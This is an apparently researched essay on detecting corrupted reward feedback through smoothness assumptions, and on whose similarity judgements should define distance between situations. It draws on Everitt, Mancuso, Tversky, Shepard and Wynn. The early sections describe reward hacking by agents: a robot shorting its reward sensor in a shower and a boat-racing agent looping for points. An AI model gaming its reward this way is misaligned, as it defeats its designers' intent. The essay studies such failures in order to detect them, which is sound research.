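# Whose notion of similarity should define the smoothness of human values

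## Finding wrong feedback by looking for jumps in value

Much of machine learning now depends on people's judgements of what is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to shape the behaviour of chatbots, raters score or compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Other systems learn from points in a game, from sensors, or from watching a person work. All of these signals are sometimes wrong. Raters get tired, misread questions or are fooled by fluent answers, and sensors break. A system trained on the uncorrected signal will learn the mistakes too, and if a mistake earns a high reward, training will steer the system towards it.

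One proposal for catching such mistakes relies on a hunch that values are *smooth*, meaning that two situations that are almost the same should be worth almost the same. A rating far out of line with the ratings of very similar situations is therefore suspect. But the test needs a measure of how similar two situations are, which the ratings don't include. Two letters of advice that differ only by the word "not" are close if similarity is measured by counting the words that differ, but they may be far apart in every way that matters to the person who follows the advice. Someone has to choose the measure, and people who choose different measures will find different mistakes.

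### Why a learner cannot tell true reward from corrupt reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent moves among *states*, which are situations it can be in, such as being on a particular square of a board or in a particular room of a house. At each step the agent takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The standard theory assumes that the reward the agent receives is the one people care about.

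In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption. In their model, a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, every state has a true reward, what the state is really worth, and an observed reward, what the agent gets. A corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one and can differ between states. Their running example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In a real case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

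This is worse than ordinary noise, which averages out if the agent measures often enough, because the shower gives the same wrong reading on every visit.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for the world it is actually in. Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns an agent that must treat any true reward and any corruption as possible. For such an agent, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

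The proof compares two possible worlds in which the robot gets identical readings, as a house with two rooms illustrates. Suppose the robot reads 0.2 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one world the sensor works and the shower is better. In the mirror world the kitchen is worth 0.8 and the shower 0, and the sensor turns every value *x* into 1 − *x*. Because the readings are identical, the robot behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at each step. A robot that always showers has no regret in the working-sensor world and a regret of 0.8 per step in the mirror world. If it splits its time evenly, its regret is 0.4 per step in each world, and no plan can bring the larger of the two regrets below that.

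The same argument works in general. Let the best policy in some world collect *M*, the worst collect *m*, and the robot's policy collect *G*. The robot's regret is *M* − *G* in that world and *G* − *m* in the mirror world. These sum to *M* − *m*, so the regret is at least half of *M* − *m* in at least one of the two worlds.

A learner therefore needs some assumption about what corruption looks like. Everitt and colleagues point out that all their examples violate one obvious candidate, that the observed reward is always close to the true one. In the shower, for instance, the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is little or nothing. They instead assume that designers can vouch for certain safe states and that at most *q* of the remaining states are corrupt. They show that even under these assumptions, an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence and tries to maximise the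 true reward does nearly as badly as possible in some environments, because nothing it can observe distinguishes the corrupt states from the sound ones.

Settling for less than the maximum observed reward does help. An agent that picks at random among all the states with high observed reward (called *quantilising*) will usually land on a sound one, provided that sound ones are common. In an easy environment with plenty of good states and at most one state in a thousand corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In small simulations on a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile and four good ones, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. The quantilising agents averaged true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. Quantilising reduces the risk of relying on a single bad tile, but the agent never learns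 which tile is bad.

The agent needs information from another state to find the bad tile, but in the standard setting it learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues proposed richer feedback, such as a person in the kitchen who can tell the robot what showering is worth. If the agent can get a reading on a given state from more than 2*q* places, and at most *q* of those places are corrupt, a majority vote gives the state's true reward.

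### The smoothness test

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, a paper for a workshop on AI safety, found a way to get a check out of the ordinary reward signal. They added a distance between states. For any two states *x* and *y*, the rewards *R* should satisfy

|*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

The left side is the gap between the two rewards, and the right side is the distance between the states. A distance, or metric, assigns a number to every pair of states. The number is zero for a state and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third state never makes the total shorter. Mathematicians call a function that satisfies this kind of limit *Lipschitz*. Individual fairness, the requirement that an algorithm treat similar people similarly, inspired this limit.

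Given a distance between states, the rewards of nearby states are evidence about a state's reward. The method assumes that the true reward satisfies the condition everywhere and that the corruption is "spiky", meaning that corrupt states violate the condition more than sound states do.

The learner gets past the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming that corrupt states stick out from their surroundings as spikes. Assuming only that the true reward is smooth would not be enough, because a smooth reward turned upside down is still smooth, so the mirror world would remain possible. In the mirror world, nearly every state is corrupt and the corrupt states do not stick out, so the assumption about spikes excludes it. The assumption also excludes many errors that could happen in practice. For example, a rater might give every long answer a few points too many, with the bonus growing gradually with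 length. The test would miss this error because it produces a slope rather than a spike.

Mancuso and colleagues measure how badly a state offends in two ways. They count the other states with which it violates the condition, and they also add up the sizes of the violations. For a state *x*, the total is the sum, over all other states *y*, of

max(0, |*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)| − *d*(*x*, *y*)).

The printed formula has "min" where this one has "max", which must be a mistake, because with "min" every real violation would contribute zero and harmless pairs would contribute negative numbers.

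The detection algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Collect the observed rewards of the states the agent has visited.
2. Compare every pair and work out each state's violations.
3. Take the worst offender first, mark it as corrupt and set it aside, so that its clashes no longer count against its neighbours.
4. Carry on down the order, marking any state that still clashes with an unmarked one.
5. Stop when the unmarked states are all consistent with one another.

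The order matters because each violation involves two states. A sound state next to a spike also has a violation, so an algorithm that marked every state with a violation would discard the spike's sound neighbours too. The method outputs only a set of suspect states, so it works alongside any common reinforcement learning algorithm.

### A corner of the grid, by hand

One of the two test environments is a small grid called "Corners". In one corner, the agent observes a reward of 11, but the true reward is 6. The two cells next to that corner, each at distance 1 from it, show rewards of 7 and 6.

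| Pair of cells | Gap in observed reward | Gap allowed by the distance | Excess | Gap allowed if every distance is five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (11) and neighbour (7) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Corner (11) and neighbour (6) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Neighbour (7) and neighbour (6) | 1 | at least 1 | 0 | at least 5 |

Among these three cells, the corner has two violations and a total excess of 7. Its neighbours have one violation each, with excesses of 3 and 4. The corner is therefore removed first, which leaves no violation between the other two. The condition also gives a range for the corner's true value, which is 6. A cell at distance 1 from a 7 must lie between 6 and 8, and a cell at distance 1 from a 6 must lie between 5 and 7, so the corner must lie between 6 and 7.

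If every distance is multiplied by five, the allowed gaps become 5 while the observed gaps are still 4 and 5, so no pair violates the condition and the test misses the corrupt reward. If the distances are multiplied by four, only the corner and the cell that shows 6 violate the condition. That violation counts equally against both, so these three cells alone give no reason to blame the corner. If neighbouring cells were instead half a unit apart, the corner's true reward of 6 would violate the condition with the 7 beside it, and the test would flag two correct values.

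Anyone who picks a distance decides both which situations are near each other and how much value may change per unit of distance. The rewards don't determine either choice. Suppose the corner held a charging point, and whoever defined the distance thought this made it a different sort of place, ten units from every other cell. The 11 would then pass the test, which would stay as strict as before for all the other cells. These choices are easy to overlook on a grid because counting the steps between cells seems so natural, but there are no steps to count between two pieces of medical advice or two answers to a political question.

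### How far the method has gone

The detection worked in the experiments. An agent that used it ended with a true reward of 64, compared with 48 for an agent that trusted the corrupt rewards. Training took 57,000 episodes (complete runs through the environment), about twice the 31,410 needed by an agent with access to the true reward. The agent that trusted the corrupt rewards settled on its inferior policy after 5,421 episodes, so training with detection took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

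These results come from toy grids, where the true reward is known and the corruption has the shape the theory assumes. They show that the algorithm works as intended when its assumptions hold, but they provide very little evidence about whether human ratings meet those assumptions. The theory of Mancuso and colleagues allows any metric. They supplied one by hand in the experiments and left learning a metric to future work.

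Nobody seems to have published a direct successor. Other researchers have got round the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming that only a limited share of the data is corrupt, which requires no measure of distance. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong preference labels as sparse outliers among mostly correct ones. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses the Huber contamination model, a classical statistical model in which an adversary may replace a small share of the samples with anything. This approach suits random errors, since a second visit to the same state will probably give a correct reading, but it doesn't suit the shower, where the reading is wrong every time.

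Smoothness has other uses, which also raise the question of how to measure distance. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reward a simulated robot according to how well a camera image matches a written goal. These rewards often change abruptly, so the researchers compare states that are close together in time and penalise the reward model when the change in reward is out of proportion to the change in state. This smooths the whole reward function rather than identifying corrupt states. In a simple task where a car has to climb a hill, it reduced the difference between the learned and true rewards from 0.311 to 0.233 on a standard measure.

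They measured distance as the straight line between the lists of numbers that describe each physical state. They chose this measure because it is simple and widely applicable, but they concede that measuring distances between states "remains an open research problem". They did not apply the penalty to their two harder tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target and a robot hand turns a cube. For those they relied on a separate technique that uses the symmetries of the task. I find it most telling that they left the penalty out at roughly the point where straight-line distance is no longer a believable measure of closeness.

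Language models have no physical state to measure, so researchers use the numbers inside the network. *TDRM* (2025) includes a smoothness score for reward models that grade reasoning step by step. The score divides the change in value from one step to the next by a distance between the two steps, then averages the result over many pairs. The distance comes from the model's own hidden states, which are lists of numbers it computes while reading the text. The paper specifies cosine similarity, which goes up as two states get closer, so the formula presumably needs an inverted form of it. A model's smoothness then depends partly on how that same model represents the steps.

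*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the test on real people. The researchers used a small language model to represent each prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and used the embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In a dataset of harm ratings called PluriHarms, 35.7% of 673 comparisons were inconsistent. All of those comparisons came from just seven pairs of prompts, and when the researchers examined the pairs, they found that only three said the same thing in different words. The other four, which account for 392 of the comparisons, differed in ways that justified some gap in the ratings, so the embedding had put those prompts too close together.

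Anyone who uses the test on human values has to say where the distance should come from, and there are four main answers. One is to ask people how similar they find the situations and build the distance from their replies. Another is to take the distance from a neural network, which has learned from large amounts of data to place some items close together and others far apart. A third is to measure distance only in causal variables, the features that change a situation's value when they alone change. The fourth is that there is no neutral distance, because calling two situations similar already involves a judgement about which differences matter.

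## What people's similarity judgements are, and whether they form a distance

The most direct way to find out which situations are alike is to ask people. Psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with pictures, words and sounds rather than with outcomes that people hope for or fear. Some findings suggest that people's responses vary smoothly across a map that places similar things close together, but others cast doubt on whether one fixed map can capture what people mean by "similar".

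### From answers to a map

The simplest method is to show people two items and ask them to rate how similar they are. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, analysed ratings from 0 to 10 for pairs of pictures within three sets, which contained 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables. Each set has 7,140 pairs, and covering them took 71,400 ratings from about 1,200 people. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of pictures, so 1,000 pictures would make almost half a million pairs.

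Other researchers show people three items and ask which is the odd one out, so that nobody has to turn a feeling of likeness into a number. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used a dataset of 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects. Those objects form over a billion possible triplets, so an algorithm has to infer most of the similarities from a small sample. People can also show similarity by how far apart they place things. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch fixed one item to a board and had people put a second item at whatever distance felt right.

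*Multidimensional scaling* turns people's similarity judgements into a map. It places each item at a point, compares the distances between points with a table of dissimilarities, and moves the points until the fit stops improving. In Shepard's version, only the order of the dissimilarities matters, so more similar pairs should end up closer together. The remaining mismatch is called stress. Marjieh and colleagues needed four dimensions to bring stress below the customary limit in all their data. In a flattened version of the map, birds and reptiles formed separate groups, and the fruits spread out by colour.

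Distances on a finished map always obey the rules for a metric, because they are measured in straight lines between points. This would be true even if people's answers broke every one of those rules, and only the stress would show that they had. Chater and Vitányi point out in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* that researchers can only infer psychological distance indirectly, and that the existence of a psychological space is controversial even for pure tones.

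### Why people's responses should vary smoothly

The best reason to expect smoothness comes from Roger Shepard's 1987 paper *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*. Generalization here means extending a response from one case to another, as when someone who fell ill after eating a berry avoids berries that look like it. Shepard proposed that the strength of generalization *g* falls off exponentially with distance *d* on the psychological map:

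*g*(*d*) = e^(−*d*)

In suitable units, a person extends the response at full strength to an identical berry and at 37% strength to a berry one unit away, falling to 14% at two units and 5% at three.

Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, restate the reasoning behind the curve. The harmful berries belong to some natural kind, which occupies a region of the map. The person knows the region includes the berry they ate, but not how big the region is or where it lies. Suppose the map is a line and the region is one, two or four units long, with equal probability. A region four units long that covers the first berry has a 75% chance of covering another berry one unit away, a region two units long has a 50% chance, and a region one unit long has no chance. The average is 42%. The same calculation gives 17% at two units and 8% at three, which is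 already close to the exponential curve. Shepard found that the result depends very little on which sizes the person considers likely.

This curve implies the smoothness condition from the spike test. Let *z* be the berry that caused the illness, and let *x* and *y* be two new ones. By the triangle inequality, the distances from *z* to *x* and from *z* to *y* differ by at most *d*(*x*, *y*). The curve never drops by more than one unit per unit of distance, so the person's wariness of *x* and of *y* also differs by at most *d*(*x*, *y*).

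However, the smoothness is in what people expect, and the world itself may not be smooth. Each berry is either poisonous or not, and the gentle slope reflects the person's ignorance of where the edge of the poisonous region lies. Shepard and Kannappan simulated the effect of learning on this slope, using a small neural network with 20 stimuli in a row. After the network had learned that stimuli 10 and 12 had a consequence and that stimulus 9 did not, its response dropped sharply at the boundary. A jump in an expert's ratings may likewise mark an edge that the expert has learned about and a novice has not.

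In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, the exponential curve fit similarity ratings fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation for animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables. A quadratic curve did almost as well, so the evidence for a steep drop that levels off is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also asked 2,406 people a question closer to Shepard's theory: if one animal has a certain (fictitious) enzyme, how likely is it that the other has it too? For these answers, the curve explained only 52%, 32% and 20% of the variation, respectively.

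Similarity ratings also matched enzyme judgements only partly, with a correlation of 0.71 for animals and just 0.36 for vegetables. Noise accounts for some of the gap, since two random halves of the vegetable enzyme data barely agreed with each other. Even so, someone who wants to know how far people would extend a judgement of value should probably ask them that directly, rather than how similar two things are in general.

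### Judgements that break the rules

The derivation above needed a true distance, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people's similarity judgements don't form one. A distance is the same in both directions. But when Tversky asked 69 students to choose between two phrases, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between the groups. Students gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first.

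Tversky replaced the map with lists of features. In the *contrast model*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θf*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A* − *B*) − *βf*(*B* − *A*).

Here *A* and *B* are the features of items *a* and *b*. *A* ∩ *B* are the features they share, *A* − *B* are those only *a* has, and *B* − *A* are those only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are weights. People attend more to *a*, the item they are asked about, so *α* is larger than *β*. As an invented example, suppose the shared features of North Korea and China count for 5, North Korea's own for 2 and China's own for 6, with *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5.

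The asymmetry in ratings has been hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, failed to find it in two experiments, one using some of Tversky's pairs. They found it only when the same people rated both directions one after the other, and the averages were then 4.22 and 3.97 on a nine-point scale. Tversky had already acknowledged that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in others.

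The triangle inequality matters more. Tversky's example, adapted from William James, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics (in 1977), but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, worked out what the inequality requires of similarity ratings. If similarity is e^(−*d*), adding distances means multiplying similarities, so

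*Sim*(*A*, *C*) ≥ *Sim*(*A*, *B*) × *Sim*(*B*, *C*).

Under the multiplicative triangle inequality, if Jamaica and Cuba have a similarity of 0.6, and so do Cuba and Russia, then Jamaica and Russia must have a similarity of at least 0.36, the product of the two scores. The researchers tested this rule on 431 people using 40 triplets. Random ratings would break it 25% of the time, but 41% of participants broke it for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and 59% did for razor, knife and fork. Violations were significantly more common than chance in 14 of the 40 triplets. The researchers chose triplets likely to produce violations, so the result shows that violations happen but not how common they are in general.

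### Similar in what respect?

The example of the three countries works because the basis of comparison changes halfway through. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued more generally that any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so calling them similar is uninformative unless we specify the respect. Once we do, that respect provides the explanation and the word "similar" adds nothing.

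Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took the objection seriously but replied that the act of comparing two things determines the respects in which they are judged similar. In one demonstration, people looked at an ambiguous shape that could have three prongs or four. When it appeared beside a three-pronged shape, they often listed "three prongs" as a shared feature, and when it appeared beside a four-pronged shape, they often listed "four prongs". Similarity is therefore orderly enough to study, but an item has no fixed set of features that can be reused in every comparison.

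A distance built from answers to "how similar?" may rank pairs differently from one built from answers to "how different?". Tversky found that 67% of one group considered West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group considered them more *different* from each other than Ceylon and Nepal. People know more about the two Germanies, so more shared features and more differences come to mind.

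Tversky also reported that similarity judgements depend on which other options are shown. Asked which country was most like Austria, 49% of people chose Sweden and 36% Hungary when the third option was Poland. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, replicated the effect when people chose one option, but did not find it in their combined results when people ranked all the options. Part of the original effect may be vote-splitting, since Norway takes votes from Sweden even if nobody's view of Sweden has changed. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues, in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, found that a third option can also have the opposite effect. In their experiments with spirals and lines, a distractor that was clearly a worse match than a nearby option made that option more popular.

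Robert Nosofsky proposed a repair in 1986 that keeps the map but lets attention stretch and shrink it. The distance becomes

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *c* [ Σ *w*ₖ |*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ|^*r* ]^(1/*r*).

The sum runs over the dimensions of the map, and *x*ₖ is the position of *x* on dimension *k*. The weights *w*ₖ add up to 1 and represent how much attention each dimension gets in the current context. The constant *c* sets how finely people discriminate overall, and *r* sets how differences on separate dimensions combine. When *r* = 1, the differences add up. Similarity is again e^(−*d*).

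A hypothetical map with two dimensions, location and politics, shows what the weights do. On this map, Jamaica and Cuba differ by one unit in politics only, Cuba and Russia by one unit in location only, and Jamaica and Russia by one unit in both. With *c* = 4 and *r* = 1, the distances are as follows, with similarities in brackets.

| Pair | Equal weights | Location 0.9, politics 0.1 | Location 0.1, politics 0.9 |
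|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica and Cuba | 2.0 (0.14) | 0.4 (0.67) | 3.6 (0.03) |
| Cuba and Russia | 2.0 (0.14) | 3.6 (0.03) | 0.4 (0.67) |
| Jamaica and Russia | 4.0 (0.02) | 4.0 (0.02) | 4.0 (0.02) |

Every column obeys the triangle inequality. The violation appears only when someone thinks about location for Jamaica and Cuba and then about politics for Cuba and Russia. Those two pairs each get a similarity of 0.67, while Jamaica and Russia get 0.02. The repair is weak because nothing independent of the answers determines the weights, as Yearsley and colleagues object in their paper on the triangle inequality. A researcher can usually find weights that fit after the fact.

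### A vision model that takes context into account

One way to meet this objection is to predict the weights from the context and test the predictions on new data. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this. It used an existing dataset in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers turned each answer into six puzzles, one for each rejected image. The model was given the two chosen images and the rejected one, with the central image as context, and had to pick out the rejected one as the odd one out.

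A vision model represents each image as a list of 768 numbers. Born and colleagues trained a small network to turn the central image *c* into a matrix *B*_c, which emphasises some directions in that space and suppresses others. The similarity of images *i* and *j* is then

*s*(*i*, *j* | *c*) = (*B*_c *x*ᵢ) · (*B*_c *x*ⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the adjusted lists for the two images. In one puzzle the images were a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model without context rejected the dog, presumably because the other two are vehicles. With a deer as the central image, the person had rejected the canoe, and so did the context-sensitive model.

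The researchers trained on about a million trials and tested on another 125,710. One model, which others had already tuned to human similarity judgements, identified the odd one out 57.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Retraining it on the new task without context raised this to 59.8%, and adding context raised it to 68.7%. Context improved all six models by roughly seven to ten percentage points over retraining without it.

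That is a substantial gain, but reweighting may not explain all of it. People had chosen the images for their likeness to the central one, so a model that isn't given the central image lacks the reference point they used. A model with a single fixed distance could also use the central image, by rejecting whichever image lies furthest from it, but Born and colleagues report no comparison with such a model. Only one person answered each trial, so some of the apparent context effects may be differences between individuals.

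### How much of the smoothness condition survives

Asymmetry in similarity judgements does little harm. The gap in value between two situations is the same whichever comes first, so if people give a distance of 2 in one direction and 3 in the other, the smaller distance limits the gap. Averaging the two would also work, and ratings differ little between directions anyway.

Violations of the triangle inequality are more serious, because limits on differences in value add up along a chain. Suppose a designer treats three similarities from the table as distances, so that Jamaica and Cuba are 0.4 apart, Cuba and Russia are 0.4 apart, and Jamaica and Russia are 4 apart. Someone rates Jamaica 4 and Russia 1 as places for a holiday. The direct comparison allows this gap of 3, but Cuba's rating cannot be within 0.4 of both. The spike test will therefore mark at least one of the three ratings as corrupt,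 even if all of them are sincere.

Holding the context fixed removes this problem, since each column of the table is a proper distance. Values that are smooth in one column are also smooth in the others, but the limit may have to be looser. Changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 can change a distance by a factor of nine. If a weight falls to zero, no factor is large enough, because situations that differ only on the ignored dimension are at distance zero and must have the same value. So the general idea that similar things have similar values still holds when the context changes, but the spike test's numerical threshold does not carry over.

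A designer who doesn't know which context a rater had in mind could take the largest distance across all contexts. The result is still a metric, and values that are smooth in at least one context are also smooth under it. In the table, though, it puts the three countries 3.6, 3.6 and 4 apart, so most spikes would go undetected. The designer could instead ask about similarity in the setting where the ratings were made. For example, people who rate medical answers for safety would also judge how alike the answers are for a patient who will act on them. But Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, argue that judging similarity and choosing between options have important features in common. Whatever distorts a person's ratings might therefore also distort their similarity judgements, and the distance would then make the distorted ratings look consistent.

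## The case for human similarity judgements in learning values

People's similarity judgements may be untidy, but there is a practical reason to give them to a machine that has to learn values. People can rate only a tiny share of the situations the machine will meet, so it has to extend each rating to other cases it treats as similar. If it groups cases as people do, it will apply each rating to the cases the person had in mind; otherwise, it will apply even sound ratings to the wrong cases.

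*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot assistant that steals candy and is penalised by its owner. The owner hopes the robot will avoid similar wrongs without having to commit each one first. A robot that grouped the theft with other actions involving sweets might stop baking and keep stealing. Wynn and colleagues call the agreement between two agents' similarity judgements *representational alignment*, and they measure it as the correlation between the two sets of judgements over the same items. They argue that this alignment helps a machine learn values quickly and safely, though it isn't enough by itself.

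### How similarity turns a few ratings into predictions

Their learners use a *kernel*, a table of similarities between every pair of actions. From the table and the ratings so far, the learner predicts the value of actions nobody has rated:

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

Here *y* is the list of ratings, *K* holds the similarities among the rated actions, and *K*\* holds the similarities between them and new actions. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the ratings. *K*\* gives more weight to the rated actions that resemble the new one, and *K*⁻¹ keeps near-duplicates from counting twice.

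A kernel also implies a distance. If the similarity table meets a mathematical consistency condition and gives every action a similarity of 1 with itself, the distance between *x* and *y* is √(2 − 2*k*(*x*, *y*)), where *k* is their similarity. In any set of values such a learner can predict, the values of two actions differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. A designer who adopts people's similarity table therefore assumes that values are smooth in this sense, and the learner will do badly wherever they aren't.

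Wynn and colleagues worked out which mistakes in the table matter most. In their simplest case there are two rated actions, whose similarity to each other is *p*, and one new action, whose similarity to both is *s*. The formula then reduces to

*ŷ* = *s*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*).

Suppose that stealing candy is rated −2 and stealing a coin −1, with 0 as neutral. Their similarity to each other, *p*, is 0.5, and a new kind of theft has a similarity, *s*, of 0.6 to each of them. The predicted rating for the new theft is −1.2. A learner that underestimates *s* by 0.3 predicts −0.6, which is off by 0.6. A learner that underestimates *p* by 0.3 predicts −1.5, which is off by 0.3. The error in *s* matters more because *s* scales the whole prediction, while *p* only corrects for the overlap between the two old actions.

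This ordering may not hold with many ratings. The paper's general formula doesn't reduce to the simple one for two ratings, so it probably contains a mistake. Redoing the algebra for *n* ratings gives *s* times their sum, divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*p*. When *n* is large, a small error in *p* matters about *s*/*p* times as much as the same error in *s*. Misjudging how similar the new actions are to the old ones is therefore worse as long as they resemble the old ones no more than the old ones resemble each other. This is reasonable to expect when both come from the same pool, as they did in the experiments.

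### A similarity table made from the answers

Wynn and colleagues first tried this in simulation. They gave each of 50 actions a morality score between −3 and 3. At each step, the learner picked one of ten available actions and received its score plus random noise. The researchers computed the perfect similarity table from the morality scores, so two actions were similar exactly when their scores were close. To make the table less accurate, they replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers and recomputed the similarities.

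In more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of kernel learner, the closer a learner's table was to the true one, the more reward it collected and the fewer immoral actions it took. The correlations were 0.65 to 0.75 for reward and −0.70 to −0.80 for the number of immoral actions.

The researchers also ran Thompson sampling, a standard method that keeps a separate record for each action and uses no similarities. Below a certain level of alignment, the kernel learners did worse than this baseline, presumably because a bad similarity table leads the learner to dismiss good actions that it wrongly groups with bad ones. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, makes a similar point about robots, that the structure designers build in is useful "only if correct".

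The simulation confirms the algebra, but it can't show that *people's* similarity judgements help, because the perfect table already contained the answers, so values were smooth across it by construction.

### Fifty actions and ten values

The human study collected similarity judgements and value judgements from different people. Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from a dataset called ETHICS, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 rated individual actions from 0 to 100, with 20 people for each of ten values. All 400 participants were English speakers in the United States.

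The learners took their similarities from 20 language models, of which 16 were embedding models and four were versions of GPT that rated each pair directly. None matched people's judgements very closely, with correlations with the human table ranging from 0.06 for the two lowest models to 0.40 for GPT-4. Single words may be easier for models. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), even small language models tended to agree with most people about which terms were alike.

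Each learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and got feedback on each choice. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning. Wynn and colleagues repeated this 100 times per model. They counted an action as bad if its average rating was below 50. The table gives the correlation between a model's alignment with people and each outcome. Positive numbers are good in the two score columns, and negative numbers are good in the two columns for bad actions.

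| Value | Score while learning | Bad actions while learning | Score on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
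| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten values, models with more human-like similarities did better on the new actions. The similarities between old and new actions mattered most, consistent with the algebra. For morality, alignment on those pairs alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the score on new actions, compared with 0.50 for alignment on pairs of old actions only.

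The benefit while learning was smaller, and the safety result is mixed. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the better-aligned learners took more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad actions had ratings just under 50, while seriously bad actions became much rarer. Most people would probably prefer this, but the claim that learning is safer depends on taking into account how bad each action is.

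Difficulty is the clear exception. Wynn and colleagues report no significant benefit on new actions, and the correlation even has the wrong sign. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. It's also possible that people don't consider difficulty when they judge how similar two actions are, much as their similarity ratings of vegetables poorly predicted which ones they expected to share an enzyme. The same table of human similarity judgements can therefore work for one kind of value and fail for another.

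A control experiment supports this. The researchers replaced the human ratings with the number of characters in each description and compared the human similarity table with one based on length. During learning, the length table scored 80 and the human table 70. On new actions both did poorly, at 44 and 48. When the task was morality, the human table scored 71 on new actions and the length table 52. So human similarity judgements don't help with every learning task.

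These comparisons between models are correlations, and models that are closer to people may also be better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues therefore also mixed increasing amounts of the human table into each model's table, and performance improved for every model. This is better evidence because only the table changed.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models that choose actions themselves. In another test, nine of them, including GPT-4 and several Llama 3 models, read a list of past actions and rewards and then picked the next action. Alignment had a correlation of only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral actions. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral action during learning, so they had little room to improve. They had already learned from their training which of these actions people disapprove of. Newer models would presumably find the task even easier,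 so a harder one would be needed to tell whether human-like similarity still helps them.

### Learning from few examples

The idea that a model needs less data if it judges similarity as humans do comes from work on images. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's experiment. The two know the same materials but group them so differently that the alchemist will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

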